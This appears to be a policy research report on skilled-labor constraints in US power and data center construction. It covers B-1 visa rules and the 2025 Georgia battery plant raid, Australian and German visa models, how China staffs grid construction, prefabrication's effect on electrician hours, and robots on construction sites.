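A person on a B-1 business visa may install, service or repair industrial equipment bought from a company outside the United States, according to the State Department's *FACT SHEET*. Citizens of some countries, including South Korea, can come for up to 90 days without a visa by registering through a system called ESTA. Neither route has an annual cap.

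The visitor must have special skills that the seller needs to fulfill its contract. Visitors may supervise or train construction workers but may not do construction work themselves, according to PolitiFact. A technician from a Korean transformer maker can therefore assemble and test the transformer but can't help wire the rest of the substation. This route suits power projects because many large transformers and turbines come from abroad, and the manufacturer's technicians know them best. But nobody has defined exactly where installing a machine ends and building the plant around it begins.

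### The raid in Georgia

On September 4, 2025, federal agents raided a battery plant that Hyundai and LG Energy Solution were building near Savannah, Georgia. They arrested 475 people, including 317 South Koreans, in the largest single-site operation in the history of Homeland Security Investigations (Kang 2026, *Georgia Hyundai ICE Raid*). Of the Koreans, 170 had entered on ESTA visa waivers and 146 on business or tourist visas (The Asia Business Daily, *First Meeting of Korea-U.S. Visa Working Group*).

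The authorities suspected those arrested of living or working in the country illegally. Charles Kuck, a lawyer for four of the detained Koreans, told reporters that many were engineers and equipment installers doing work the B-1 visa allows (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The authorities and Kuck could both be partly right, since some people may have installed machines while others did ordinary construction. The search warrant named only four people, none of whom were among the detained Koreans (Han, 2026, *Over 300 Korean workers take legal action against US gov't*).

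A week later, Hyundai's chief executive, José Muñoz, expected the raid to delay the $4.3 billion plant by two to three months, according to Fortune (2025). If 317 people miss two and a half months of work, the direct loss is only about 66 person-years. That loss could hold up such a large plant probably because the missing people knew how to set up its machines and local workers couldn't quickly take over.

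The raid also disrupted sites that agents never visited. LG ordered staff and contractors who had entered through ESTA to leave the country and advised those on B-1 visas to stay in their hotels, a source told Insurance Journal (2025). LG had seven US factories at the time, four of them under construction, and workers were leaving other sites in large numbers, according to Jin and Shirouzu.

US officials confirmed in later talks with South Korea that visitors on B-1 visas or ESTA may install, inspect and maintain equipment bought abroad. By mid-November, about 50 of the engineers had returned and the government had reinstated more than 100 visas, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Battery manufacturing engineers return to Hyundai-LG site in bitter epilogue*. Financial News (2026) reported that the plant was ready to start operating in April 2026.

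A year after the raid, people in the industry told Kang that Korean companies were sending fewer workers and hiring more locally, but still couldn't find enough skilled technicians. Congress hasn't created a visa for short technical assignments. Companies can sometimes use visas for investors' employees or for transfers within a company, but these cost too much and take too long for a job of a few weeks. More than 300 of the detained Koreans have begun filing claims against the government. Some have gone back to work at American battery plants on the same B-1 visas they held during the raid, which suggests that the visa wasn't the problem in their cases.

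### How enforcement affects the existing workforce

Immigrants make up around 30 percent of construction trades workers but, by rough estimates from census surveys, only about 15 percent of electricians. Licensing and long apprenticeships probably explain much of the difference. Many immigrant electricians are citizens or permanent residents, so immigration enforcement directly threatens the jobs of only a small part of the electrical workforce.

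Immigration enforcement can delay electricians indirectly, because they can't wire a building until other crews have poured the concrete and put up the walls. In a mid-2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors, 28 percent of construction firms said immigration enforcement had affected them in the previous six months. Only about 5 percent reported a visit from agents. More often, workers stayed away after a raid or a rumor of one, or a subcontractor lost part of its crew. The survey covered all kinds of construction, so it doesn't show how much time data center or power plant projects lost.

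### What Australia and Germany do differently

Australia recruits foreign electricians and lineworkers through its Skills in Demand visa, which lasts up to four years and can lead to permanent residence. Electricians in many countries can take a skills assessment before they move. Those who pass can get a provisional license, work under supervision while they learn Australian rules, and then apply for a full license. The United States could copy this fairly easily, because foreign electricians can already work under supervision in most states.

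Since 2024, Germany's "recognition partnership" has let some skilled workers start a job before the authorities recognize their training. Workers need a job offer, at least two years of vocational training, and basic German, and the employer helps them complete the recognition process after they arrive. The language requirement probably keeps out more electricians than the paperwork does.

Both countries still report a shortage of electricians, so a better visa doesn't guarantee enough applicants. The United States would compete with them for the same workers, although its high pay would help.

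### Wages, safety and apprenticeships

Unions object most strongly to the H-2B program. The Laborers' International Union says it floods the labor market with "exploitable foreign workers," according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Seasonal Visa Reversal Breaks From Foreign Labor Crackdown*. Migration that Works (2026), a coalition that campaigns for migrant workers, argues that the visa ties each worker to one employer, so someone who complains about unpaid wages or unsafe work risks having to go home in debt. It says this also worsens conditions for Americans in the same industry. But Economic Policy Institute's *Rider in the House Homeland Security appropriations bill* estimates that about 25,000 of the 169,000 H-2B workers in 2024 had changed employers.

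The wage objection is strong where data centers have pushed pay up. H-2B employers generally have to pay the local average for the occupation. Around Abilene, where data centers outbid small local firms, that average could be well below what a data center contractor already pays, so the contractor could save money by recruiting abroad. The government could prevent this by requiring contractors to pay H-2B electricians the same as their other electricians. Contractors that are really short of electricians would still want the visas.

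The Italian injury study partly supports the unions on safety, because even experienced workers had more injuries when they were new to a job. A foreign electrician also has to learn a new electrical code and perhaps a new language. But the realistic alternative during a boom is often an American beginner, who is just as new to the site and knows much less about the work.

Unions also fear that contractors will stop training apprentices if they can hire trained workers from abroad. The fear is reasonable, but unions are also wary of training too many people for a temporary boom. Workers on three-year visas would suit such a boom better than new apprentices with forty-year careers ahead of them. The government could address both concerns by giving visas only to contractors that also employ a minimum share of apprentices.

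Employers mainly argue that other solutions are too slow. AGC (2026), the general contractors' association, is lobbying for relief from the cap on H-2B visas. CSIS wants states to agree to recognize each other's licenses, and it wants bridge courses for electricians who trained abroad.

### How many workers could reform add?

The H-2B change now before Congress would do little for electrical work. According to Pabian Law, a House spending bill for fiscal 2027 would exempt employers from the cap of 66,000 regular visas if the Department of Labor had approved them for H-2B workers in each of the past five years. Those employers are mostly landscapers and resorts. An electrical contractor new to the program wouldn't qualify, though it would face less competition for the visas under the cap.

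The quickest useful reform would be to spell out which tasks B-1 and ESTA visitors may do on a construction site and make sure immigration agents follow the same rules. This wouldn't need a new law and could take effect within months. If it brought in 500 more commissioning engineers a year for three months each, they would add only 125 person-years of work. At the rate planned for the small Mount Shasta substation, that would be enough to test about 375 substations. However, visitors could work only on equipment bought abroad.

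Bringing in large numbers of foreign electricians would require a new visa. Suppose Congress created 10,000 three-year visas a year for experienced electricians, equal to about 8 percent of the H-2B total for 2026. Suppose also that each electrician did 80 percent as much work as a journeyman in the first year and 100 percent after that.

| Year after the first arrivals | Foreign electricians | Output, in journeymen | Data centers they could wire per year |
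|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 4 gigawatts |
| 2 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 9 gigawatts |
| 3 and later | 30,000 | 28,000 | 14 gigawatts |

The last column uses Abilene's rate of roughly 2,000 person-years of electrical work per gigawatt. By the third year, the visas would add about 3.4 percent to the country's electrical workforce. That is a small share, but enough to staff more than a dozen Abilene-sized sites at their peak, and employers could send these workers where local electricians are scarcest.

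If Congress passed such a law in 2027, agencies would probably need a year to write the rules and employers another six months to hire, so the first electricians might arrive in late 2028 or 2029. That is at least two years before an apprentice who starts in 2027 becomes a journeyman.

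## How does China staff and organize its power construction?

In 2025, China added about 550 gigawatts of generating capacity and 47,529 kilometers of transmission line at 220,000 volts or more, according to *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (Ding, Sun and Yang, 2026). Capacity grew by roughly 410 gigawatts in the twelve months to October 2026, judging by the growth rate in Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026).

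China builds its power infrastructure with almost no foreign workers. A few state-owned groups plan and manage the projects, and rural migrants do much of the physical work.

Wind and solar made up 440 of the 550 gigawatts, so the total overstates the need for workers in scarce trades. At least 117 gigawatts were rooftop panels and other small solar installations, according to State Grid's *社会责任报告 2025* (2026), and small local crews can put those up.

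### Who does the work

State Grid runs the grid in 26 provinces and regions with over 1.1 billion people, and Southern Grid runs most of the rest. Two other groups, PowerChina and Energy China, design and build power plants, dams and some grid projects. All four are state-owned. State Grid has roughly a million employees or more, depending on which affiliates are included, Southern Grid has nearly 300,000, and the two construction groups have well over 100,000 each. These totals are a poor guide to the number of builders, since most grid employees run and repair the existing network.

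An ordinary 500,000-volt line in Chongqing shows how the groups divide the work. The acceptance record from State Grid Chongqing Electric Power lists the company's construction branch as the owner, an Energy China institute as one of two designers, and Chongqing's transmission construction company, which State Grid also owns, as the builder. Most provinces have such a company, and its crews also work in other provinces. A Shanghai company, for example, built part of a line across the Gansu desert.

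These firms use subcontractors, who supply crews by the job. This lets a builder expand quickly, but it can leave nobody clearly responsible for a worker's training or wages. State Grid says it is still correcting illegal subcontracting and promises that migrant workers will get their wages on time.

In early 2025, nearly 10,000 people were building a 1,901-kilometer line from the upper Jinsha River to Hubei, according to Huanqiu's *电力高速路 瞬传清洁电*. At the peak of foundation work, the Sichuan section alone had more than 1,000 local recruits. One villager had learned on the job to mix concrete and lay grounding wire. Specialist crews then put up the towers and strung the conductors.

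Migrant construction workers earned an average of about 5,500 yuan (less than $800) a month in 2023, according to the official survey of migrant workers. Tower climbers usually earn more. At these wages, a Chinese builder can afford a second shift or a few hundred extra workers much more easily than an American contractor can.

Construction crews work long hours. CRI Online's *Construction of Zhejiang Section of Gansu-Zhejiang ±800 kV UHVDC Project Speeds Up* (2025) describes a crew of 20 who worked on a tower from 5 to 10 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. to avoid the midday heat. In Chongqing Daily's *超级工程”建设揭秘* (2025), a tester at a converter station said the team worked 20 days in a row at the most critical time, often until two or three in the morning. China's labor law normally limits overtime to 36 hours a month. Even two extra hours a day over those 20 days would have exceeded that limit,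 though employers can get approval for irregular schedules.

### A permit that takes weeks

Anyone who does electrical work, welding or work at height in China needs a special operations permit. Applicants must be at least 18 and have finished lower secondary school. They take a safety course, usually lasting a few weeks at most, and pass a written and a practical exam. The permit lasts six years, with a review after three. Firms that install or test power equipment need a separate permit from the energy regulator.

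China's electrician's permit shows only that its holder knows the safety rules for one kind of work, so it is not equivalent to an American journeyman's license, which in Texas takes 8,000 supervised hours. People who go on to test relays or run a substation usually spend about three years at a vocational school or college first, and State Grid runs its own technical college. China probably doesn't produce fully skilled technicians much faster than the United States does, but it lets far more people start useful work early, because a beginner can do one narrow job under a foreman.

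### Standard parts and steady work

State Grid has used standard designs for substations and lines for about two decades, so each new substation looks much like the last. It also specifies standard connections for major equipment, which means transformers of the same class from different factories fit the same foundation bolts and control cables. A crew can therefore pour the foundation before it knows which factory will supply the transformer.

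Standardization also makes bulk purchasing easier. Under a framework contract, the buyer fixes the specification and terms in advance, then orders equipment as projects need it. State Grid planned to invest more than 650 billion yuan in 2025, according to Huanqiu's *特高压建设火热 多家公司中标大额电网采购订单*, and several manufacturers announced large orders from State Grid that spring.

Some of the testing has also moved off site. A single State Grid center tests the control and protection systems of all the company's direct-current lines by connecting them to a real-time simulation of the grid. Sun and Li (2025) report that the center was due to test ten projects that year, up to eight of them at once. Engineers can find a wrong setting there before it delays a crew in the desert by days.

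Builders also make some structures in factories. At the Barkol converter station in Xinjiang, strong winds and snow leave only about seven working months a year, so builders used prefabricated parts for the outer wall and 8 kilometers of cable trench. State Grid also buys substations in factory-made modules.

Machines do most of the heavy work. In the Tengger Desert, crews pressed steel casings 1.5 meters wide 15 meters into the sand, filled them with concrete and pulled the casings out again. Crews stringing the Jinsha line used a system that simulates the pull in advance and monitors the equipment during it. *China builds world's highest UHVDC transmission project* (Ding, 2025) puts the efficiency gain at about 25 percent. State Grid is starting to use robots for line work. But people still assemble each tower in the Zhejiang crew's section by hand, from about 4,500 steel parts and more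 than 20,000 bolts. In the mountains, mules carried steel to the cableways, and a cableway could take a month to deliver one 143-ton tower.

Chinese crews can keep these skills because they usually have another project to go to, while Vogtle's crews had no next reactor to build. State Grid started nine ultra-high-voltage projects in 2025 and finished six. (In China, ultra-high voltage means at least 800,000 volts for direct current or a million for alternating current.) Energy China's order backlog is nearly 3 trillion yuan, according to Quartr's *China Energy Engineering (3996) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). That is more than six years of revenue at the 2025 rate, though it includes foreign and non-power projects. PowerChina has also found work in computing and data centers, where its new contracts passed 10 billion yuan for the first time in 2024, according to its *2024年年度报告* (2025).

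Solar and wind crews may have less steady work from now on. China had about 2,040 gigawatts of wind and solar in October 2026. The national plan for 2026 to 2030, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, calls for a grid that can absorb more than 2,800 gigawatts of new energy by 2030. Reaching 2,800 would require adding about 180 gigawatts a year, less than half of what China added in 2025. But the target is a minimum, and China has often passed such targets early.

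### From Hami to Chongqing

The line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing runs about 2,260 kilometers and can carry 8 gigawatts. It cost 28.6 billion yuan, or about $3.9 billion. CCTV calls it the fastest-built Chinese ultra-high-voltage line of more than 2,000 kilometers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Xinjiang and Chongqing agree to work toward a line |
| 2012 | The authorities shelve it because Chongqing can't use that much power yet |
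| August 2018 | State Grid and the national energy regulator agree on Chongqing as the destination |
| May 2020 | State Grid starts a preliminary feasibility study |
| July 20, 2023 | The national planning agency approves the project |
| August 8, 2023 | Construction starts |
| March 2025 | Testing starts at the Barkol converter station |
| June 10, 2025 | The line starts delivering power |

A converter station at each end changes alternating current to direct current or back. Building the Chongqing station took more than 2,000 workers at its peak and over 170 large machines. The site had ridges and gullies that differed in height by up to 66 meters. Crews worked day and night in two shifts, moved nearly 3 million cubic meters of earth, and leveled the main areas in four months. The project manager told Chongqing Daily that each day saved on leveling brought the whole project forward by a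 day.

The Shanghai company's crew arrived in Gansu in December 2023 and finished in January 2025. More than 110 kilometers of its route crossed uninhabited land without a phone signal. Estimates of the whole workforce are vague. Seetao's *China's first! UHV channel!* (2025) refers to "tens of thousands" of builders, a figure that may include everyone who worked on the line at any time.

The project was not quite finished when it opened. Five days before the opening, technicians in Chongqing were still testing the synchronous condensers, large spinning machines that steady the voltage. Officials expected the line to deliver 50 million kilowatt-hours a day that summer, about half the daily average needed to reach its annual target of 36 billion.

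The ordinary 500,000-volt line in Chongqing took more than 29 months from the start of construction to trial operation, so 22 months is not typical of all Chinese lines. According to Wang (2023), the Communist Party secretaries of both Xinjiang and Chongqing attended the Hami line's ground-breaking. A project with that kind of backing probably gets the best crews and receives equipment first.

### How much of the speed comes from labor?

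Fast approval affected the line's opening date more than fast construction did. Construction took 22 of the 61 months between the start of the preliminary study and the first power. The project would have taken 83 months if the crews had worked half as fast, and about 142 if approval had taken ten years instead of a little over three.

Delays to large American power lines often come before construction. SunZia, a 550-mile direct-current line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years in development before construction began in 2023. The Hami line also took 13 years to get from the first agreement to construction, but that was because Chongqing didn't need the power at first. Once it did, the government settled the route and approvals fairly quickly.

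Land rules and cheap financing also help. In Shanxi province, for example, a builder in principle doesn't have to acquire the land along a transmission line and pays one-time compensation instead. State Grid can borrow about as cheaply as the Chinese government, and it doesn't need to sign up customers for each line before it starts. People along the route have much less power to stop a project than Americans do, which speeds construction but is also a drawback of the system.

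Labor matters more to the number of lines China can build at once. If each of the nine ultra-high-voltage projects started in 2025 needed 10,000 people at the same time, they would need 90,000 in total. That would be a serious problem for the United States, which has 131,900 lineworkers, but China had about 46 million migrant workers in construction in 2023. The housing slump had also pushed about 10 million migrants out of construction in the previous two years, so many people with construction experience were looking for work. Faster permits alone wouldn't let the United States build as many lines at once as China does.

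### Does China use fewer hours?

Chinese companies publish kilometers, gigawatts and money spent, but rarely hours worked, so nobody can tell from public figures whether a Chinese crew needs more or fewer hours per tower than an American one. Dividing each country's output by its workforce would be misleading because China builds more solar farms and longer lines, and its statistics count many power project workers under general construction.

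The Jinsha line provides a check on one American estimate. At the CSIS rate of 0.05 person-years per megawatt, an 8-gigawatt line would need 400 person-years. The nearly 10,000 people on the line would have done that much work in about two weeks. If the project averaged 5,000 people for two years, it took 25 times as much labor as the CSIS rate implies. Much of the difference must come from terrain and from distance, which the CSIS rate ignores, but Chinese builders may also use more people because labor is cheap.

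### What the safety figures leave out

China's National Bureau of Statistics reports 1.04 accidental deaths per 100,000 workers in industry and commerce for 2025. The American rate for all workers is more than 3. The Chinese figure leaves out most road accidents, which cause about a quarter of American deaths at work, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. Chinese managers can face severe penalties after a fatal accident, so some deaths probably go unreported. The figure also covers everything from factories to shops, so it doesn't measure how dangerous power construction is.

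State Grid says it had no "larger" or worse safety accidents in 2025. Under Chinese rules, an accident counts as larger if it kills at least three people, seriously injures at least ten, or causes direct losses of at least 10 million yuan. The statement could still be true if many accidents had each killed one or two workers. Deaths among subcontractors' crews are especially easy to miss if each company counts only its own employees.

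Some of the rules are strict. Crews must stop ultra-high-voltage installation when the wind reaches force 6, about 25 miles an hour, which prevents this work at Barkol for nearly a quarter of the year. But builders under pressure to finish can ignore such rules. In November 2016, a work platform collapsed inside an unfinished cooling tower at the Fengcheng power station in Jiangxi and killed 73 people. Government investigators found that the crew had removed the supporting forms before the concrete was strong enough. The owner had shortened the schedule without properly checking whether that was safe.

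### China's own shortages

China also reports a lack of skilled workers. At the end of 2016, three ministries forecast that the power equipment industry would be short of 9.09 million people by 2025. This number is even less reliable than the American ones. The industry had 8.22 million workers in 2015, and the ministries expected it to need 17.31 million by 2025. The forecast shortage is the difference between the two, which would be right only if nobody entered the industry for ten years. The forecast also covers factories rather than construction sites.

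The aging of the migrant workforce is better documented. The average migrant worker was 43 in 2023, up from under 36 a decade earlier, and the share over 50 had doubled to about 31 percent. Several cities have restricted construction work for men over 60. Tower crews in the Gobi offer little besides pay to young people, who can often find indoor work closer to home.

Testing may be the tightest limit for now, as it could be in the United States. Sun and Li say State Grid's test center is working day and night at full capacity. Villagers can learn to lay grounding wire in a few days, but training more of them doesn't increase the center's capacity to test converter controls.

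## How much site work can factories take over?

Factories can take over much of the assembly that electricians now do on site, but little of the final testing. China's State Grid already buys some substations in factory-made modules, and American data center builders increasingly buy their electrical rooms this way. This can greatly reduce on-site hours, but total hours fall much less because most of the work moves to the factory.

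### What arrives already assembled

The simplest prefabrication happens in an electrical contractor's own shop. Workers cut and bend conduit and mount it on racks, and electricians on site hang each rack and join it to the next. Simonian and Korman surveyed 55 US contractors for *Prefabrication within the Electrical Construction Industry* (2013). The contractors' most common products were outlet and switch boxes and prewired leads for light fixtures. The average shop had only four to six workers.

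Larger products combine whole machines. A skid is a group of components on an open frame, and a power skid typically carries switchgear, a transformer and a backup supply, already wired together. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, calls a skid with walls and a roof a module. In September 2026, Schneider Electric introduced power skids and modules of 2 to 2.5 megawatts, so a gigawatt would take at least 400 of them.

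An e-house is a factory-built enclosure that arrives with its switchgear and controls already wired. The engineering firm Wunderlich-Malec (2025) sells one for substations that can include relay panels, batteries and chargers, communications equipment, and panels where the cables from the yard connect.

In a gas-insulated substation, the breakers and bus sit inside sealed metal tubes filled with insulating gas. The manufacturer ships large sections ready to bolt together, but the joints must stay very clean, so the manufacturer's specialists usually supervise the work. Mobile substations have their transformer, switchgear and relays on trailers and can be running within days. Utilities mostly use them as temporary replacements, since road weight limits restrict their size.

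Some solar builders set up a tent at the edge of the site, where workers attach panels to frames before vehicles carry them to the rows. The crew can work in the shade at a steady pace, but this is still field labor and draws on the same local workers.

### A conventional substation and a modular one

| Task | Conventional substation | Substation with an e-house |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations and buried grounding | On site | On site |
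| Control building | On site | In the factory |
| Installing and wiring switchgear, relay panels and batteries | On site | In the factory |
| Unpacking and storing the parts for that building | On site | Mostly disappears |
| Lifting and anchoring the e-house | Not needed | On site |
| Setting the main transformer | On site | On site |
| Connecting power and control cables from outside | On site | On site |
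| Testing each panel | On site | In the factory, with some repeats after transport |
| Testing the whole system and energizing it | On site | On site |

The main time saving comes from doing factory and site work at the same time, as planners intended at Vogtle. *Innovative design of modular and prefabricated electrical substations* (Abedi, 2026) describes a small substation at a petrochemical complex in southern Iran. A factory 1,200 kilometers away built it as six modules of 20 to 30 tons each. The project took 23 weeks, compared with 46 for conventional construction, but the 46 weeks must be an estimate because nobody built the same substation conventionally.

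Utilities have also found that the control building can delay the rest of a project. In nVent's *How PG&E uses prefabricated buildings to bolster resilience, reliability and safety*, an employee of the California utility PG&E says the building often determined the schedule when crews built it on site. nVent supplies prefabricated buildings, but PG&E had its own reasons to switch to them.

A factory-built control building still leaves a lot to do outside. In the Wisconsin substation study, most of the above-ground hours went into major equipment, bus and cable, and much of that work is in the yard.

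### Hours removed and hours moved

The most useful count of labor hours comes from a Denver hospital. In *A Value-Based Cost-Benefit Analysis of Prefabrication Processes in the Healthcare Sector*, Antillón, Morris and Gregor studied four factory-built products: bathrooms, exterior wall panels, the walls behind patients' beds, and overhead racks of pipe, duct, conduit and cable tray. The racks most closely resemble data center work.

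| Hours of work | Overhead racks | All four products |
|---|---|---|
| If built on site (estimate) | 31,070 | 170,800 |
| In the factory | 28,280 | 121,000 |
| Still on site | 7,500 | 20,320 |
| Change in site hours | −76% | −88% |
| Change in total hours | +15% | −17% |

Of the roughly 150,000 hours of work removed from the site, four-fifths moved to a factory and one-fifth were eliminated. Nearly all the eliminated hours came from the bathrooms. The racks took more total labor than building on site would have, perhaps because they needed frames, extra joints and careful lifting.

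The subcontractors estimated the site-built hours, and one of the three authors worked for the general contractor, Mortenson. But a contractor promoting prefabrication has little reason to understate its benefits. Mortenson's *Prefabrication Benefits & Drivers for Successful Implementation* (2014) also concludes that prefabrication doesn't significantly reduce overall labor hours. The four products cost 6 percent more than site-built ones would have, but they shortened the schedule by about 10 percent.

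Other evidence suggests that people get more done in a shop. Electrical Contractor's *Contractors are embracing prefab as a business strategy* cites industry research that puts labor productivity at 70 to 80 percent in a shop and 45 to 60 percent in the field. If these figures measure the share of paid time spent on productive work, then at the midpoints of those ranges, 100 hours of productive work take about 133 paid hours in a shop and 190 on site. Nadi's *Construction Labor Productivity Benchmarking* compared wall panel work on five Wisconsin projects and found less idle time in the shop, but the shop was more productive only for panels smaller than 90 square feet.

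Contractors estimate modest savings from prefabrication. Those in Simonian and Korman's survey reported average time savings of 11 to 20 percent. In *Prefabrication* (2017), a survey by the construction consultancy FMI, 48 percent of contractors reported saving less than 5 percent of their annual labor hours, and only 14 percent considered their prefabrication process effective. The surveys had no common baseline, and many of the contractors prefabricated only a small part of their work.

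Bontigui and colleagues expect far more from a fully modular data center. In their model of a 50-megawatt hall, the electrical and mechanical work takes 12,000 site hours per megawatt. Moving it to factories reduces site hours by 63 percent, to 4,500, and licensed electricians' site hours by about 85 percent. These figures exclude factory labor. The model also looks inconsistent. It has about 300 workers at the peak, and even if all 300 worked throughout, each would need 2,000 hours to finish the hall, but the model allows only 7 to 11 months for this stage.

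The Stargate campus in Abilene is another reason to doubt an 85 percent reduction. A factory made 60 percent of its electrical infrastructure, yet the campus still took roughly 1.6 to 2.1 person-years of electrical site labor per megawatt. Bontigui and colleagues say electricians work 30 to 40 percent of a data center's construction hours. That share of their 12,000 hours per megawatt is 1.8 to 2.4 person-years, before any work moves to factories. The comparison is rough, and Abilene might have needed many more electricians without the factory, but a reduction of 85 percent would probably still be visible.

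The same model estimates that full modular construction takes about 36 percent less time than building everything on site, or 30 percent less than current practice, which already includes some preassembled equipment. The manufacturer Flex claims a similar reduction of 30 percent (Martucci, 2026, *Modular approach can speed data center construction by 30%*). Vendors that advertise reductions of 50 to 85 percent usually count only the installation of their own product.

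### Why factory hours are easier to staff

A factory can divide an electrician's job into narrow tasks, as the wartime shipyards divided a shipwright's. One worker might attach the same set of cables to the same breaker all week, and each station might end with a test. Contractors told Simonian and Korman that average labor rates were 15 to 30 percent lower in their shops because they could use more apprentices there.

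State licensing laws generally cover electrical installation in buildings, so people who assemble equipment in a factory often don't need an electrician's license. They also work indoors, go home every night, and don't lose their jobs when one data center is finished. Those conditions can make up for lower pay. Bontigui and colleagues put the effective cost of a field electrician at about $63 an hour, including overtime and site premiums, while factory workers average $33.

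The factory can also be in a region with more workers. Most existing data centers are in urban areas, but 67 percent of those planned or under construction are in rural ones, according to a Pew analysis cited in EC&M's *The Rural Data Center Revolution*. Amazon's partners build its modules in Houston, Salt Lake City and Topeka.

This advantage disappears if the shop hires from the same pool as the site. The Denver hospital's racks came from a warehouse a few miles away, and the prefabrication shop in Frederick, Maryland, employs members of the Baltimore union local. Such shops help with crowding and weather, but they add little to the supply of electricians.

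### What keeps work on the site

Prefabrication requires much earlier decisions than site work does. Engineers have to calculate fault currents and coordinate the protection relays for the whole facility before they can finalize any skid. A late change can reopen the design and add about eight weeks. The Construction Industry Institute's *Industrial Modularization* (2013) identified more than 100 differences between planning modular and conventional projects, nearly half of them in the basic design stage. Yet only 21 percent of the contractors in FMI's 2017 survey planned their prefabrication during design.

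Transport also limits how much a factory can assemble. Without a special permit, a truck's load can be at most 102 inches wide. A standard trailer can carry about 24 tons, but one of Schneider's 500-kilowatt power modules weighs 25 tons. Loads wider than about 16 feet often need a bridge review that takes one to three weeks in each state. A module narrow enough to avoid the review in Virginia may still need one in Ohio. Builders can split a module into smaller pieces, but then site crews have more joints to connect.

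The factories are busy. The manufacturer Vertiv takes more than a year to deliver its modular systems, according to Bontigui and colleagues, and the switchgear and transformers inside a module can take 12 to 18 months to arrive. Late and faulty modules can also add site work, as they did at Vogtle. Supporters of modular construction say more than 95 percent of factory work passes inspection the first time, compared with 60 to 70 percent of field work. But some operators and contractors complain that field crews had to fix unreliable modules.

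Local inspectors can't easily check factory wiring inside a finished enclosure. The US electrical code generally lets them accept this wiring if a recognized laboratory has listed the equipment. A custom e-house may instead need a state inspection at the factory or a field evaluation after delivery. Local inspectors still have to check the connections crews make on site.

Unions have resisted prefabrication for decades. In 1967, the Supreme Court upheld a Philadelphia carpenters' agreement that let them refuse to install factory-prepared doors, because it preserved work they had traditionally done on site. *Modeling and Likelihood Prediction of Prefabrication Feasibility for Electrical Construction Firms* found that union resistance was one of four industry conditions that significantly affected whether prefabrication was feasible. An older Utility Dive article describes substation makers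 promoting $12-an-hour factory labor as a replacement for $50-an-hour union labor, which helps explain the resistance. A prefabrication shop staffed by union members avoids much of the conflict but saves less on wages.

Even with a cooperative union and a good factory, crews must still prepare the ground, pour foundations, connect cables between modules, and test the result. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that commissioning a data center takes three to eight months. The factory can test each module alone, but the final tests require the whole installation. Technicians must also confirm that every sensor and breaker reports correctly to the building's control system, which can take tens of thousands of checks.

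Builders can save time by testing the first modules while later ones are still arriving. Some also run many of the control checks in the factory, although they have to repeat some of them after transport. Several of the fastest advertised schedules, of six to nine months, depend partly on shortened commissioning, which opens the building sooner but leaves more faults for its operators to find.

### When electrician hours fall but testing hours don't

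Suppose a region has 1,800 electricians and 60 commissioning technicians, each working 2,000 hours a year, and each megawatt of data center takes 3,600 electrician-hours and 100 technician-hours. (These numbers are invented, though 3,600 electrician-hours per megawatt is close to Abilene's rate.) The electricians can wire 1,000 megawatts a year and the technicians can test 1,200, so the region builds 1,000 megawatts a year.

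If the electrician-hours needed on site fall by 40 percent, they drop from 3,600 to 2,160 per megawatt. If four-fifths of the hours removed move to a factory, as at the Denver hospital, the factory takes on 1,152 hours per megawatt. How much the total need for electricians falls then depends on whom the factory hires.

| | Megawatts electricians can wire | Megawatts technicians can test | Megawatts built |
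|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on site | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Factory hires other workers | 1,667 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Factory hires the region's electricians | 1,087 | 1,200 | 1,087 |

If the factory doesn't take electricians from the region's sites, construction rises by 20 percent instead of 67, because a shortage of testing technicians now limits it. About 500 electricians would have no work. Adding 24 technicians would let the region build the full 1,667 megawatts. If the factory does take electricians from those sites, construction rises by only 9 percent, and adding technicians wouldn't help.

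Cutting on-site wiring work by 40 percent also shortens a single project by less than 40 percent, because commissioning still takes as long. If wiring takes ten months and commissioning five, the same crew would finish the wiring in six months, and the project would take eleven months instead of fifteen, or 27 percent less.

### What data center builders have adopted

Amazon's Project Houdini, one of the most ambitious programs, delivers sections of a server room as modules about 45 feet long, with power distribution, cabling and lighting already installed. According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026), the modules could shorten this stage of construction from about 15 weeks to two or three and save up to 50,000 electrician-hours per data center. Bontigui and colleagues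 give the saving as more than 50,000 hours per *module*, which is hard to believe because, by their other figures, four modules would then eliminate all of the roughly 200,000 electrician-hours that a whole 50-megawatt hall takes.

Other companies have concentrated on different parts of the building:

- Meta put up eight large fabric-covered halls in Ohio within about nine months of announcing them. They save time on walls and roofs but don't reduce the wiring inside.
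- Compass makes an estimated 70 to 85 percent of each building off site, and Schneider has a module factory next to Compass's campus in Red Oak, Texas.
- QTS repeats a factory-built 1.5-megawatt power unit and stores equipment in Kansas before it has a customer for it.
- Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner, is buying Vertiv's complete modular system for a 704-megawatt project in Texas.

China is trying a similar approach. In June 2026 it launched a modular power system for data centers that state media called the first of its kind (Wang, 2026, *China launches prefabricated power hub to speed data centers, cut costs*).

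Bontigui and colleagues count more than 1,000 sites that use some form of prefabrication, but these include sites with only factory-made wall panels or a few skids. The share of hours that contractors work in a shop is a better measure of how much labor moves off site. Contractors in FMI's *2024 Labor Productivity Study Part 2* (2024) spent 16 percent of their craft-hours on prefabrication and expected to spend 34 percent within five years. If total hours stayed the same, that increase would cut on-site hours by about a fifth, from 84 percent of the total to 66 percent.

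## Which power construction tasks can robots do now?

Robots now place solar panels, drive piles, drill holes, fly the first line between transmission towers and weld pipe. They don't yet pull and terminate cable on ordinary building sites, work that takes up much of an electrician's day. So far they have mostly replaced work that people can learn in days.

In the table below, a demonstration takes place in a laboratory or under staged conditions, a pilot is a trial on a real project, and commercial use means customers pay for the finished work.

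| Task | Status in late 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Placing solar panels | Commercial on a few large sites, pilots elsewhere | Unpack and fasten panels, look after the robot |
| Driving piles | Early commercial use | Load piles, refuel, supervise |
| Flying the first line between towers | Commercial | Set the tension, splice, clamp |
| Working on live distribution lines | Commercial in much of China | Control the robot remotely |
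| Marking floors and drilling holes | Commercial | Set up the robot, hang the equipment |
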